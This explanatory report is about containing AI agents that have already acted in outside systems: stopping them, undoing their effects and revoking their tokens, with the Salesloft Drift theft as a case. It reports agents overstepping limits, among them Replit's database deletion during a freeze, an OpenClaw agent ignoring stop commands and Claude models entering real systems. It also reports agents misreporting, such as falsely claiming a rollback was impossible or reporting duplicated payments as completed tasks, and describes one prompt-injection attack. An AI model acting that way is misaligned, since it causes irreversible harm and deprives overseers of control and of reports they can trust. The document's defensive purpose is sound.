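# Containing incidents in which AI agents have already acted in external systems

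## What does containment mean after an agent has acted outside its own system?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and pay bills. Much of this work takes effect in systems that belong to others, such as banks, email providers or suppliers. The term containment comes from the handling of computer break-ins, where it means limiting the harm from an incident before repairing the damage. Switching off an agent that has already acted in outside systems only partly achieves this, because it doesn't undo the payments or emails the agent has already sent.

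### How an agent's action reaches another company

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe an agentic AI system as a language model combined with external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. They say an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot because it pursues goals its users have only partly specified, makes long-term plans and acts on them. Some agents also start other agents to handle sub-tasks.

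The model itself only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format, a separate program performs the operation, and the result goes back to the model as input. Many agents make their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to other software. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the AI application requests a list of tools from each connected server, which returns their names, descriptions and input formats. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the server the tool's name and inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

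That server may be a program on the user's own machine, or it may run on another company's platform. A remote server typically checks a token or key sent with the request. Each request contains everything the server needs to process it, and the server infers nothing from earlier ones, so a company may receive a valid request with a valid key and not know what plan it is part of. For long jobs, a server can return a reference that the application uses to collect the result later. Such a job is an in-flight action, meaning that the agent has requested it but the outcome is not yet known. It may well finish after the agent has stopped.

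Up to four parties are involved in this path. The model provider trains and serves the model. The agent platform sells the product that turns the model into an agent and runs its tool calls. The deployer puts the agent to work and gives it access. The affected service is the outside system the agent acts on. One company can fill several of these roles.

The token or key is a delegated credential: it lets the agent act with authority that somebody else granted. The actions it permits can differ widely from those the deployer wanted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoices can keep moving. The vendor may be approved and the sum within the limit, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. OpenAI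 holds the person or organisation that deployed the agent responsible for the outcome.

### What changes when nobody has broken in

Cyber incident response separates containment from eradication and recovery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. For instance, responders quarantine malware or move an infected machine to an isolated network. Eradication then removes what the intruder left or used, such as malware, breached accounts and exploitable flaws. Recovery restores systems from clean backups and returns them to normal operation, and it can begin before the response ends.

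All seven of Nelson and colleagues' example incidents start with an attacker, but their definition of an incident is wider. It covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and also violations of security or acceptable-use policy, which could include an agent's mistake. The definition still fits such mistakes awkwardly, because the agent usually had permission to be in the system.

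Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recounts two cases from July 2025 in which no attacker was involved and neither agent had to break into anything. In the first, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live production database during a freeze on all changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he ran one anyway and recovered the data. In the second, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked, and each move into the non-existent folder destroyed a file. Agents can also act too quickly for any human check. The deletion at the software company PocketOS took nine seconds.

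OpenAI accordingly starts from the effect. Under its definition, an agent's malfunction or abuse counts as an incident if it did something nobody had authorised, or might well have done so, whether or not an attacker is involved. That seems the better starting point, because responders can look for an effect before they know whether a thief, a bad instruction or a misreading caused it.

An attacker may also be present, in which case the agent's permissions make the intrusion harder to spot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every step.

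The location of the harm changes the responder's job more than either of these points. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to identify all affected hosts and services "within the organization". They expect outsiders to help, and suggest authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to contain certain attacks, but their guidance assumes that the responder can disconnect the damaged machine. A deployer cannot shut down a supplier's inbox or a bank's ledger, and has to ask the supplier or the bank to act. It may not know what to ask about, because, as the six agencies warn, tools can operate outside the agent system's monitoring.

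### Containing the agent and containing its effects

Containment has two parts: containing the agent, so that it takes no further actions, and containing its effects, so that the actions it has already taken do no further harm. Responders can succeed at one and fail at the other.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same division in studying a different problem, which is what happens when users change their minds while an agent is in the middle of a task. It separates the agent's own state (its context, beliefs and gathered information) from the state of the world. An operator can always restore the agent's own state by cutting its context back to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the state of the world, and how far depends on what the agent did.

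Even the first task has more than one part. OpenAI treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and cancelling a credential does not halt work already under way. For agents that keep state between tasks, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts credentials, open commitments and the conditions that trigger an agent to act among the things that outlast a single task. An agent that looks idle may therefore still have working credentials and a trigger that could restart it.

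Restoring an agent can also make it harder to contain the effects of its actions. If an operator restores an agent to a checkpoint from before it made a payment, the money is still gone, but the agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a system called ACRFence, which addresses this danger by recording irreversible effects and restricting what a restored agent may retry. After reading the Gemini transcript, Vanlightly doubted whether such an agent should even attempt to repair the damage, because the false picture that caused it would also guide the repair.

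Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve state than to how anyone governs or recovers it. They call rollback the rarest capability.

An invented case illustrates the two tasks. A wholesale company gives an accounts agent access to its bank account, mailbox and customer database, and asks it to clear a backlog. The agent misreads the request. In ten minutes it pays three unapproved invoices, emails a confidential price list to 40 suppliers, alters 200 customer records, and triggers a supplier's ordering agent, which starts placing orders of its own. An employee notices and shuts down the accounts agent.

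If the shutdown holds and the company revokes the agent's credentials, the company has contained the agent but not the effects of its actions. Money may be on its way to three payees, 40 suppliers have a document they should not have, and staff may be reading wrong customer records. The ordering agent belongs to someone else and keeps running. Its orders start a cascade, in which one automated system's action sets off further actions by others.

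### Three classes of effect

What responders can do about each of these effects depends on whether anything can take it back.

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, can undo some effects. The 200 customer records are the natural candidate if the company has a copy from before the agent touched them. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action already has the right to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of the agent's actions may meet the first condition but neither of the others. Actions in other companies' systems will fail the third condition most often.

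Other effects can be compensated for, which means that a new action cancels the earlier one closely enough for the people concerned to accept the result, as a refund does for a charge. Zhai and colleagues, who take the idea from 1980s database research on long-running transactions, give the example of a ticket that the buyer cancels for a fee. Compensation usually leaves something behind, in this case the fee. Waghmare and Sufi therefore require that the cost of compensation be limited and knowable beforehand, and they do not accept a refund button alone as proof.

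Irreversible effects are those that neither method removes, such as a supplier's knowledge of the prices after reading the price list. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an irreversible action conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can satisfy the user in full. The result follows directly from their definitions, so it adds little new, but it correctly identifies the limit as the irreversibility of the action. A more capable model does not help once the action has been taken. It helps to give agents tools with a built-in way to undo their actions, and to leave irreversible steps until last.

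The two papers classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if somebody later deletes the stored message. Each is right about a different harm, since a correction can fix a wrong delivery date but not a leaked price. The classes therefore apply to effects rather than actions, and one action can have several effects. If the accounts agent's email also misstated the payment terms, the company could correct the terms but would still have lost the secret.

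Waghmare and Sufi also have a separate category, "hard to recover", for effects whose repair needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort. Much of what an agent does in other companies' systems would belong in this category at first. Such an effect may turn out to be removable, but only if an outside party, such as a bank clerk or a database host, agrees to remove it.

### Why the class is not fixed

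The same action can fall into different classes at different services. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. The test methods differed between browsers, so the results do not isolate the browser as the cause, but they do show that closing a tab can be undone in some cases and not in others.

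Time matters because an agent's actions can become harder to undo as backups reach the end of their retention period and cancellation windows close. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, but a payment still in a bank's queue is much easier to undo.

Other people's reliance on the result is the hardest factor to see from outside. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. The damage was less visible in a database test, where deleting a table that the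 agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a perfect match with the earlier state does not prove that a repair was good. These were small tests on made-up data, with the changes made one after another, so they do not show how often this happens in practice.

For the accounts agent, the three factors work out roughly as follows.

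| What the agent did | If responders act early | Once others have relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid three invoices | The bank may still be able to cancel a queued payment | The payee has the money, and a refund needs the payee's or a bank's cooperation |
| Emailed a price list to 40 suppliers | The mail system may still hold some messages back | Readers know the prices, and nothing removes that |
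| Altered 200 customer records | A saved copy restores the old values | A full restore would erase the staff's later entries |
| Triggered a supplier's ordering agent | The supplier may cancel orders before anyone fills them | Goods are on the road, and returns compensate only in part |

Reliable labels for all this would help, but tools do not currently come with them. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four optional hints that a tool's maker can attach: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Applications must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and none of the four indicates whether anyone can undo the effect. "Destructive" here means the opposite of "additive", so a tool that sends email could be labelled non-destructive because it only adds a message.

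Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools to their own scale and compared them with their draft ratings. The hints and ratings differed for 118 tools, and ten tools they had rated irreversible carried a read-only hint. Their own ratings also changed on review. When Sufi rechecked 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more severe class, partly because of questions about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. A responder can rarely answer those two questions from a label and has to ask the affected service while the answers are still changing.

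## How can an agent be stopped in the middle of a task?

A responder can't list all of an agent's effects until the agent stops causing new ones. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs superintelligence alignment and safety research at Meta, found that telling an agent to stop may not stop it.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, shortening the earlier text to make room for more, and her instruction to wait was lost.

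A Meta executive's screenshot shows her OpenClaw agent running repeated bulk deletion commands. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed every process on it. By then, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

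The evidence for this is Yue's own posts and screenshots. Fortune (2026) confirms her position at Meta but quotes the same post, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails. The developers' reaction supports her account, since the release notes OpenClaw (2026) published within days list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that abort a run.

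The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but three new messages also failed to stop them, probably because the software didn't recognise them as commands and passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists each of her three phrases as an abort command if sent on its own. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the current default is to add any other message to the task in progress, where the model sees it after running tools finish and before its next decision.

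### Why a stop outside the model is firmer

A message telling an agent to stop becomes part of the text from which the model works out its next step, and the model may give more weight to finishing the task. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested this by giving agents the harmless job of checking a server's health, then delivering a formal halt notice after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. After the notice, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. None of their final reports mentioned the notice when it came at the end of a command's output, while all 20 did when it came in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs on the same set-up.

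Munirathinam then moved the stop into the harness, the program that feeds the model text and runs its tool calls. When the notice appeared, the harness ended the loop itself. This stopped all 120 runs, across six models, whereas asking the agent to stop worked 23% of the time on the same task. Ending the loop is more reliable than asking because nothing is then left to turn the model's text into an action. Newer models may comply more often than these older ones, but an operator in the middle of an incident can't know whether a particular model will. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with.

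### What each stop leaves running

Operators can apply a stop in at least six places, and each leaves something running.

| Where the stop applies | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | The current plan, if the model complies | Tools already running, sub-agents, scheduled jobs |
| The running process | The agent's loop and the tools under it | Background programs, agents on other machines, jobs that restart it |
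| The job queue and scheduler | Work that has not started | The task now running |
| The gateway for tool calls | New calls that pass through it | Calls it has already forwarded, commands that bypass it |
| Outbound network access | New requests from that machine | Damage on the machine itself, tools hosted elsewhere |
| The model interface | The model's next decision | Scripts and tools that need no further decision |

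None of these stops recalls a request that another company's system has already accepted.

Killing the process worked for Yue, but it can fail to stop everything the agent started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the clean method as killing the whole process group, meaning the agent's program and what it has started, although this loses partial work. A badly timed kill can leave a command running and a lock in place, which may shut other programs out. A stop that arrives while the harness is waiting to retry may register as a failure, and software often retries after a failure. The paper's test plan therefore sends a stop at each phase of a task, repeats two of the phases 30 times to catch timing errors, and checks that no new tool call or model request follows. In OpenClaw, background processes need a separate kill command. The documentation suggests asking the agent to run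 it, which makes the stop depend on the model again.

A queued message can restart a session that someone has just stopped. When a user aborts an OpenClaw session, the software therefore cancels waiting messages before the active run, so that none can start while the session is being stopped. Sub-agents and scheduled jobs have separate queues, and a steering message in OpenClaw reaches only the current session's run. After OpenClaw's recovery system aborts a stalled task, OpenClaw may try once to continue it.

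Disconnecting the app or putting the computer to sleep doesn't reliably stop an agent. An accepted OpenClaw task can continue after the user's app disconnects. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork skips a scheduled task while the computer is asleep but, according to a notice that Willison quotes, runs it automatically when the computer wakes.

A gateway, a program through which an agent's tool calls pass, allows a more selective stop, such as blocking changes while still permitting reads. But it can't stop an agent from reaching a service another way, such as by running a command in a terminal. A network block on the agent's machine covers both routes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and that it asks outside testers to run security tests, also by default, with no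 connection except the one to the model. But during an incident, cutting the network in the middle of a request also cuts off the reply, so the responder may not learn whether the request succeeded.

Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, unless the harness switches to a backup model. It can also affect many more users than intended. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

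Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop for an agent was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it rather than the legal authority. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every site where somebody could halt an agent. That seems right, since each stop on its own leaves so much running.

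### Requests still in flight

Suppose a responder kills the accounts agent from the earlier example after it has told the bank to pay an invoice but before the bank has replied. The request may never have arrived. The bank may have made the payment, but its reply was lost. Or the request may be in a queue and go through in ten minutes. From outside, all three look the same. If the invoice is genuine, a colleague who wants it paid will check the account, find no payment and send a new one. If the first request was in a queue, it then goes through as well, and the invoice is paid twice.

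In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents make this mistake. The study ran nine models 25,930 times in LIMBO, a test environment that simulates six services, including billing and email, and can make requests go wrong in several ways. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the request was still on its way, the strongest models checked, found nothing, tried again and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Agents that had duplicated something reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so their reports are of little use to a responder.

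Li proves that more careful checking cannot solve the problem. Until a delayed request runs, every check gives the same answer as it would for a request that never runs. A procedure that eventually resends the request in the second case must therefore also resend it in the first, which produces a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If a request takes at most Δ to run and new records take at most λ to become visible, a check made Δ + λ after the request shows whether it ran. Few services publish such a limit. When Li allowed delays of up to two hours, even waiting an hour per task worked less well than using an idempotency key.

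An idempotency key is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service acts on each label at most once and returns the original result if the label arrives again. When every service in LIMBO accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. A responder who wants to finish a stopped task safely therefore needs the original key from the agent's records.

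Idempotency keys prevent a second payment but not the first, and in many incidents the first payment was already unwanted. In those cases, the responder has to find out the request's status and whether the service can still cancel it.

Some services offer a status query for checking what became of a request. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the answer needs care. A query may report the current state correctly while an older request is still on its way. A key may have expired, making it unsafe to resend the request. If the service checks authority only when it accepts a request, revoking the agent's access afterwards does not stop that request. Nobody can promise to cancel an accepted request unless the service offers a way to do so.

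Zhu and colleagues built a planner that tracks every situation consistent with the evidence so far. They gave its advice to two small models in simulated business tasks, with a separate check that blocked unsafe actions. The models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with the advice and 9 of 58 with the evidence alone. However, the planner started with a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which no responder has. In a separate comparison without language models, fixed rules and the planner each completed 28 of 37 tasks. A good checklist might therefore help a model as much as the planner's advice, though the study did not test this. For cases that stay unresolved, Zhu and colleagues recommend giving a person a record of each request, its known effects, the outcomes still in doubt and the actions still allowed.

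### Restricting an agent in stages

Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause harm. If the accounts agent is stopped after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, a colleague may pay it again. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trading agent. Killing it mid-trade may leave a bank with a position but without the second trade meant to offset its risk. The EU's AI Act requires that a stop bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

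MI9, a framework for supervising agents as they run, has four levels of restriction short of termination. At the first, the agent keeps working under closer monitoring, with human checks on risky decisions. At the second, it may finish its current task but not begin new plans. The third removes particular tools or replaces them with read-only versions. The fourth moves the agent into an isolated environment where its tool calls get realistic but fake responses, so it keeps running without affecting real systems. Restrictions may have to extend to sub-agents, because a restricted agent could otherwise delegate the forbidden work to them.

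The right level depends on whether the task itself is the problem. Letting the agent finish makes sense when it has made only one of two paired trades. It would not have helped Yue, because her agent's current task was to clear the inbox. Read-only access would have worked much better for her, since the agent could have kept making suggestions without deleting anything.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios that a language model wrote. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts. The tests did not measure whether restricting an agent in stages does less damage than stopping it suddenly, so the argument for restricting in stages relies on examples like the trading agent.

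### Stops that don't wait for a person

Yue spent three minutes typing messages before she ran to her computer. The deletion at PocketOS happened too fast for anyone to step in, so several groups have tried to stop agents automatically.

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built AIR, a system that checks for incidents after each step an agent takes. Developers write rules in plain language. Each rule includes the tool that triggers it, a description of the incident and instructions for repair. For example, one rule checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder whenever it runs Python code. If it has, the agent is told to delete the copy. After the repair, the agent abandons its original task, and AIR writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

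The tests covered an agent that writes and runs code, one that handles household objects in a simulation and one that uses a web browser, all running on GPT-5. The tasks were deliberately risky, such as putting a fork in a microwave. AIR detected 96% of the coding agent's incidents, all of the household agent's and 94% of the browser agent's. Its new rules prevented a repeat in 91% to 97% of cases. It repaired 94% of the household incidents and 91% of the browser ones. It also repaired all 122 of the coding agent's repairable incidents, but the other 445 were irreversible, so AIR could only try to prevent similar ones.

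These rates probably overstate how well AIR works. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the test sets' own lists of risks, so the rules were tailored to the tests. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85% to 96%. AIR also acts late, because checks took an average of 7 to 12 seconds and repairs took another 11 to 26. The agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair, so AIR lacks much of the advantage of a stop outside the model.

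After disclosing in July 2026 that Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that screens the model's actions in its test environments. If the classifier detects an attempt to escape the environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task does little harm in a test, which can start again, but could cause large losses on a trading desk.

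*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes limiting an automated responder to reversible steps. The system deals with intruders moving through a company's network rather than with runaway agents, but the same principle applies. It gathers information freely, takes reversible steps such as quarantining a mailbox once a second program has checked the reasoning, and leaves irreversible steps to a human. It must also supply a script for undoing each action it proposes. Disconnecting a machine needs human approval even though anyone can reconnect it, which makes sense because reconnecting it does not undo what went wrong while it was offline. The experiments covered investigation rather than containment, so the division of steps remains a proposal. The system took a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning to showing the analyst a recommendation, not including the time the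 analyst needs to decide.

Any automatic stop will sometimes halt an agent that was doing nothing wrong. About one in eleven of SENTINEL-RL's alarms was false. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5% of safe tasks. AIR's checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

Designers have to decide whether it is worse to miss a violation or to halt legitimate work. Wang and colleagues set up MI9's rule checker to err toward missing violations, because they think wrongful halts often do more harm. That may be true of a bank's routine operations, but the same setting would be a poor choice for an agent that can delete a customer's database. Starting with a reversible step, such as read-only access, makes the choice easier, since a false alarm then usually only delays the work. Passing every alarm to a person does not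 remove the problem. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

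## How is an agent's access taken back?

Anyone who has copied a stopped agent's credentials can keep using them until responders revoke the agent's access. Revoking access is most urgent when an attacker has hijacked the agent.

### A hijacked agent is a compromised identity

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular software project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description file telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. The assistant reads the file, treats the line as part of its instructions and runs the program. The attacker needs no password because the assistant uses its own permissions.

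Security teams should handle a hijacked agent the way they already handle an employee's account that an intruder has taken over. They assume that the intruder has seen everything the account could reach, cancel its credentials, and check all its actions since the takeover, including those that look normal.

An employee can be trusted again once they have a new password, but a hijacked agent may not be trustworthy even with new credentials, because the planted text can still be in its memory or in a document it will read again. Dehghantanha lists access tokens, the agent's memory, its working files and the index of documents it searches as places where a compromise can persist. OpenAI warns that planted text can carry over to other tasks and other users. If a company gives the agent new credentials before removing the text, the attacker can use those too.

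### Keys, tokens and borrowed authority

The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that a service checks against its own records. A key often works until someone deletes it, and it works for anyone who has a copy. OpenAI advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared keys.

Many online services instead use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another without learning the user's password. To connect the accounts agent to the company mailbox, an employee of the wholesale company logs in with the mail provider and approves the connection. The provider's authorisation server, which issues credentials, then gives the agent's software two tokens. The software sends the access token with every call to the mailbox, and this token typically expires after minutes or hours. It sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server, which returns a new access token when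 the old one expires. The agent can keep working this way for months without another login. A thief with the refresh token may be able to do the same, although some providers also require a secret belonging to the agent's software.

Agents often need to pass on some of this authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program trades a token it holds for a new one suited to another service. The new token can work by impersonation, where the receiving service can't tell the agent from the user, or by delegation, where the token names both the user and the agent acting for that user. If the agent then hands work to a sub-agent, a further exchange can name the sub-agent as the current actor and list the first agent as an earlier one.

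This exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling the original doesn't necessarily cancel what programs obtained with it, although a provider can choose to make it do so. Jones and colleagues also forbid services from considering earlier actors when deciding whether to allow access. So if the wholesale company blocks the accounts agent by name, a service that follows the standard will still accept a sub-agent's token that lists the accounts agent as an earlier actor.

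The list of earlier actors may also be incomplete. The OAuth 2.0 token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain of actors over several exchanges, so *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes some.

### How revocation works

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for cancelling a token. It requires providers to let clients revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that they do the same for access tokens. At the email service Resend, revoking a refresh token stops every token issued under the same approval (Resend, *Revoke Token*). At the cloud printing service ezeep, nobody can revoke an access token, which stays valid for up to an hour (ezeep, *Token Revocation*). The client is not allowed to use the token during that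 time, but someone who has stolen it still can.

An access token may keep working after it is revoked, depending on how the service checks it. Some tokens are only reference numbers that the service has to look up with the authorisation server, so the server can reject a revoked one on the next call. A self-contained token carries its own permissions and expiry time, usually with the authorisation server's signature. The service can check these without contacting the server, so it gets no notice of the revocation and accepts the token until it expires.

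*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how a service can check whether a token is still active by sending it to the authorisation server. This also works for self-contained tokens, but every check adds a message. Services may store the server's reply for a while to reduce traffic, but a revoked token can keep working for as long as they rely on the stored reply. Highly sensitive services can turn this storage off.

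A server may report that a revocation request succeeded while the agent still has access. It reports success even if the token it received was invalid, because an invalid token needs no cancelling. A responder who pastes in the wrong string therefore gets the same reply as one who has revoked the agent's token. Even after a real revocation, the change may reach some of the provider's servers later than others.

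The standard request to revoke a token also has to come from the software that received the token. A company whose agent runs on another company's platform usually can't send this request, so it has to ask the platform to send it or withdraw its approval in the affected service's settings.

### A worked example

Suppose the accounts agent receives a self-contained access token that lasts 60 minutes, and the agent makes 100 calls a minute. Ten minutes later, a responder revokes the refresh token. The agent can't get another access token, but the current one still works for 50 minutes. In that time the agent, if it is still running, or a thief using a copy of the token at the same speed, could make 50 × 100 = 5,000 more calls.

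The table compares this with other arrangements. The one-minute storage time and the ten-second delivery time are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Access left after minute 10 | Calls still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token issued at minute 0 | 50 minutes | 5,000 |
| Five-minute token issued just before minute 10 | 5 minutes | 500 |
| Introspection, with replies stored for one minute | 1 minute | 100 |
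| A revocation signal that takes effect in ten seconds | 10 seconds | About 17 |
| Introspection on every call | None | 0 |

These figures count new calls only, not requests already in flight.

A five-minute token reduces the maximum by 90%, but the agent has to renew it 12 times an hour and can't work for long if the authorisation server is down. The shorter lifetime helps only if someone also revokes the refresh token, because otherwise the agent keeps getting new tokens.

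Another approach, used in the OpenID Shared Signals work, is to tell services about a revocation when it happens. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, announced three final specifications. The Shared Signals Framework delivers security events between systems. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, including one for a revoked session, and the third specification covers changes to accounts. Under CAEP, services can use these events to reduce the access of "human or robotic users", so its scope includes agents.

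These signals work only if both the sender and the receiver support them and the receiver acts on them. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features so that different companies' products work together, but it doesn't require support for every use case it lists. The profile isn't final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review. Until a service confirms that it acts on these signals, responders should assume that a self-contained token works until it expires.

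### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens, which gave Drift access to those accounts, to copy the records. The case shows in detail how hard it is to withdraw one agent's credentials from hundreds of organisations. It offers no lessons about cleaning an agent's memory, because the thieves had the tokens and didn't need to trick the agent.

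According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code storage service, from March to June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Customers had approved Drift inside Salesforce, but Salesloft held the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably never realised that a break-in at Salesloft could expose their Salesforce accounts.

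Thieves took data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected.

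Several companies had to revoke access, and each could reach only part of it.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's access and refresh tokens at Salesforce | Drift's credentials for other services |
| From 25 August | Cloudflare, an affected customer | Its Drift user account, client ID and secrets, and all Salesloft software | Keys in the stolen support cases |
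| Announced 28 August | Google | Tokens for the Drift Email integration, and Drift's connection to Google Workspace | Drift's credentials elsewhere |
| 28 August | Salesforce | All Salesloft integrations | Drift's credentials outside Salesforce |
| By 5 September | Salesloft | OAuth tokens, by changing its client keys, and then Drift itself | API keys that customers managed themselves |

The first revocation came two days after the last known theft from Salesforce, and it was too narrow. Someone had used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but Salesloft told customers that the problem did not affect them if they hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Google confirmed the email access only on 28 August, when it advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

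On 20 August, Salesloft also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. But Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Customers who reconnected at once therefore issued new tokens to a system that wasn't yet secure. Salesloft reported no theft of these new tokens in its notices, but it would have been safer to secure Drift first.

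Some customers learned what had happened only later. PagerDuty's *Salesloft Drift Data Breach* (2025) says that Salesloft told the company on 20 August of a security issue and on 23 August of an attack. On 27 August, Salesloft recommended further steps for customers who managed their own connections. Cloudflare (2025) also heard on 23 August, six days after the thieves had exported the text of its support cases. The export took just over three minutes, so a token that expired after five minutes could still have allowed it. Limiting how much data one request can export would have helped more.

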